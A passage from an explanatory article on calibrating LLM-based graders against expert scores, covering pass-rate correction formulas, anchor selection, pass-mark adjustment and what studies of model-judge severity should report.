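Sensitivity is the share of good work that the model passes, and specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7 and the model passes 60% of the work, the corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. This model's raw pass rate is too high when less than 75% of the work is good, and too low when more than 75% is.

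This correction can be less precise than ignoring the model and spending the same human effort on scoring a random sample. In the most favourable case, where half the work is good and model verdicts are unlimited, a model that is equally accurate on good and bad work has to be right about 85% of the time to be worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

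Lee and colleagues' formula allows the anchors to contain a different share of good work from the items being evaluated, whereas subtracting an average difference fails in that case. In the ten-essay example, the model is 1.8 points too lenient on the five weakest essays and 0.2 points too lenient on the five strongest. If the anchors were all weak essays, subtracting the average difference would leave a batch of strong ones 1.6 points too low. However, Lee and colleagues assume that the model makes errors at the same rates in both sets, which may be untrue if the bad anchors are more obviously bad than the bad items being evaluated.

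The simplest protection is to choose the anchors at random from the work that needs scoring. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the prompt on essays that later serve as anchors, because this makes the model's errors look smaller than they are.

### Whose standard should move?

All these methods bring the model's results closer to the experts', which takes little effort and is easy to undo if someone keeps the original scores. This is the right choice when the experts have the authority to set the standard. Otherwise, the adjusted results will reflect any error in the experts' standard.

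Sometimes differences between the experts need to be addressed first. In the university study, the two instructors' averages differed by 0.65 points, more than ChatGPT differed from their joint average in any course. Calibrating ChatGPT to the joint average wouldn't help a student marked only by the stricter instructor. The instructors could mark some sample answers together and discuss where they differ, or a statistical model could adjust their scores for severity. For a criterion like "quality", on which they don't agree at all, the rubric probably needs rewriting.

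Moving the pass mark is the most direct solution if the only decision is pass or fail. Raising the pass mark for the model's scores from 6 to 7 passes the same five essays as subtracting a point from every score, without assuming that the same correction is right elsewhere on the scale. Two pass marks become awkward when people and models mark the same exam, because the school would have to explain the difference to students. In that case, converting the scores and keeping one pass mark is easier to defend.

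There is a good case for changing the pass mark for everyone if outside evidence shows that it is wrong, for example if many students who barely pass can't cope with the next course. A difference between the model's scores and the experts' scores isn't evidence that the pass mark is wrong.

Telling the model to be stricter can have side effects. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. With the normal prompt, it picked a winner in 26% of comparisons between equally good answers. A stricter instruction about ties reduced this to zero, but the model then detected only 50% of the smallest real differences, down from 94%. The researchers first concluded that the prompt had changed the model's standard without affecting its ability to tell answers apart, but they withdrew that claim in a later version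 of the paper. A numerical correction is more predictable, and anyone can check it on new essays.

### What a study should report

Usami and colleagues propose that every LLM evaluator should come with a datasheet, as measuring instruments do. Their datasheet separately lists how often the model reports a difference where there is none, how often it prefers an answer because of its position, how large a difference in quality must be for the model to detect it, and how readily it declares a tie. This separates the model's standard from its ability to discriminate. They also list conclusions their results don't support, such as that the best of the three models they tested is a good evaluator in general.

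Their datasheet covers comparisons between pairs of answers, so it has no entry for severity on a rating scale. A study that compares a model's scores with experts' scores needs to add at least the following:

- The exact model version, prompt, rubric, scale and settings, with the dates of scoring, since a severity figure may not survive the next update.
- Who the experts were, how many scored each item, how well they agreed with each other, and whether the reference is one person's score, an average or an adjudicated score.
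- Both means and both standard deviations, the mean signed difference with a confidence interval, and the correlation. These should be separate for each criterion, and for each course or type of work if there are enough items.
- How the offset changes from weak work to strong work, preferably using a second expert's scores to sort the items.
- For any pass mark, the number of wrongful passes and the number of wrongful fails, not only the percentage of matching verdicts.
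- How the researchers chose the anchors, which correction they used, and how large the errors were before and after it on items that played no part in setting it.

Publishing the item-level scores is better still, because readers can calculate whatever the paper leaves out. Arawjo's checklist also includes the effective number of human scores behind each corrected result, so that readers don't mistake 1,000 model scores corrected using 30 human scores for 1,000 human scores.
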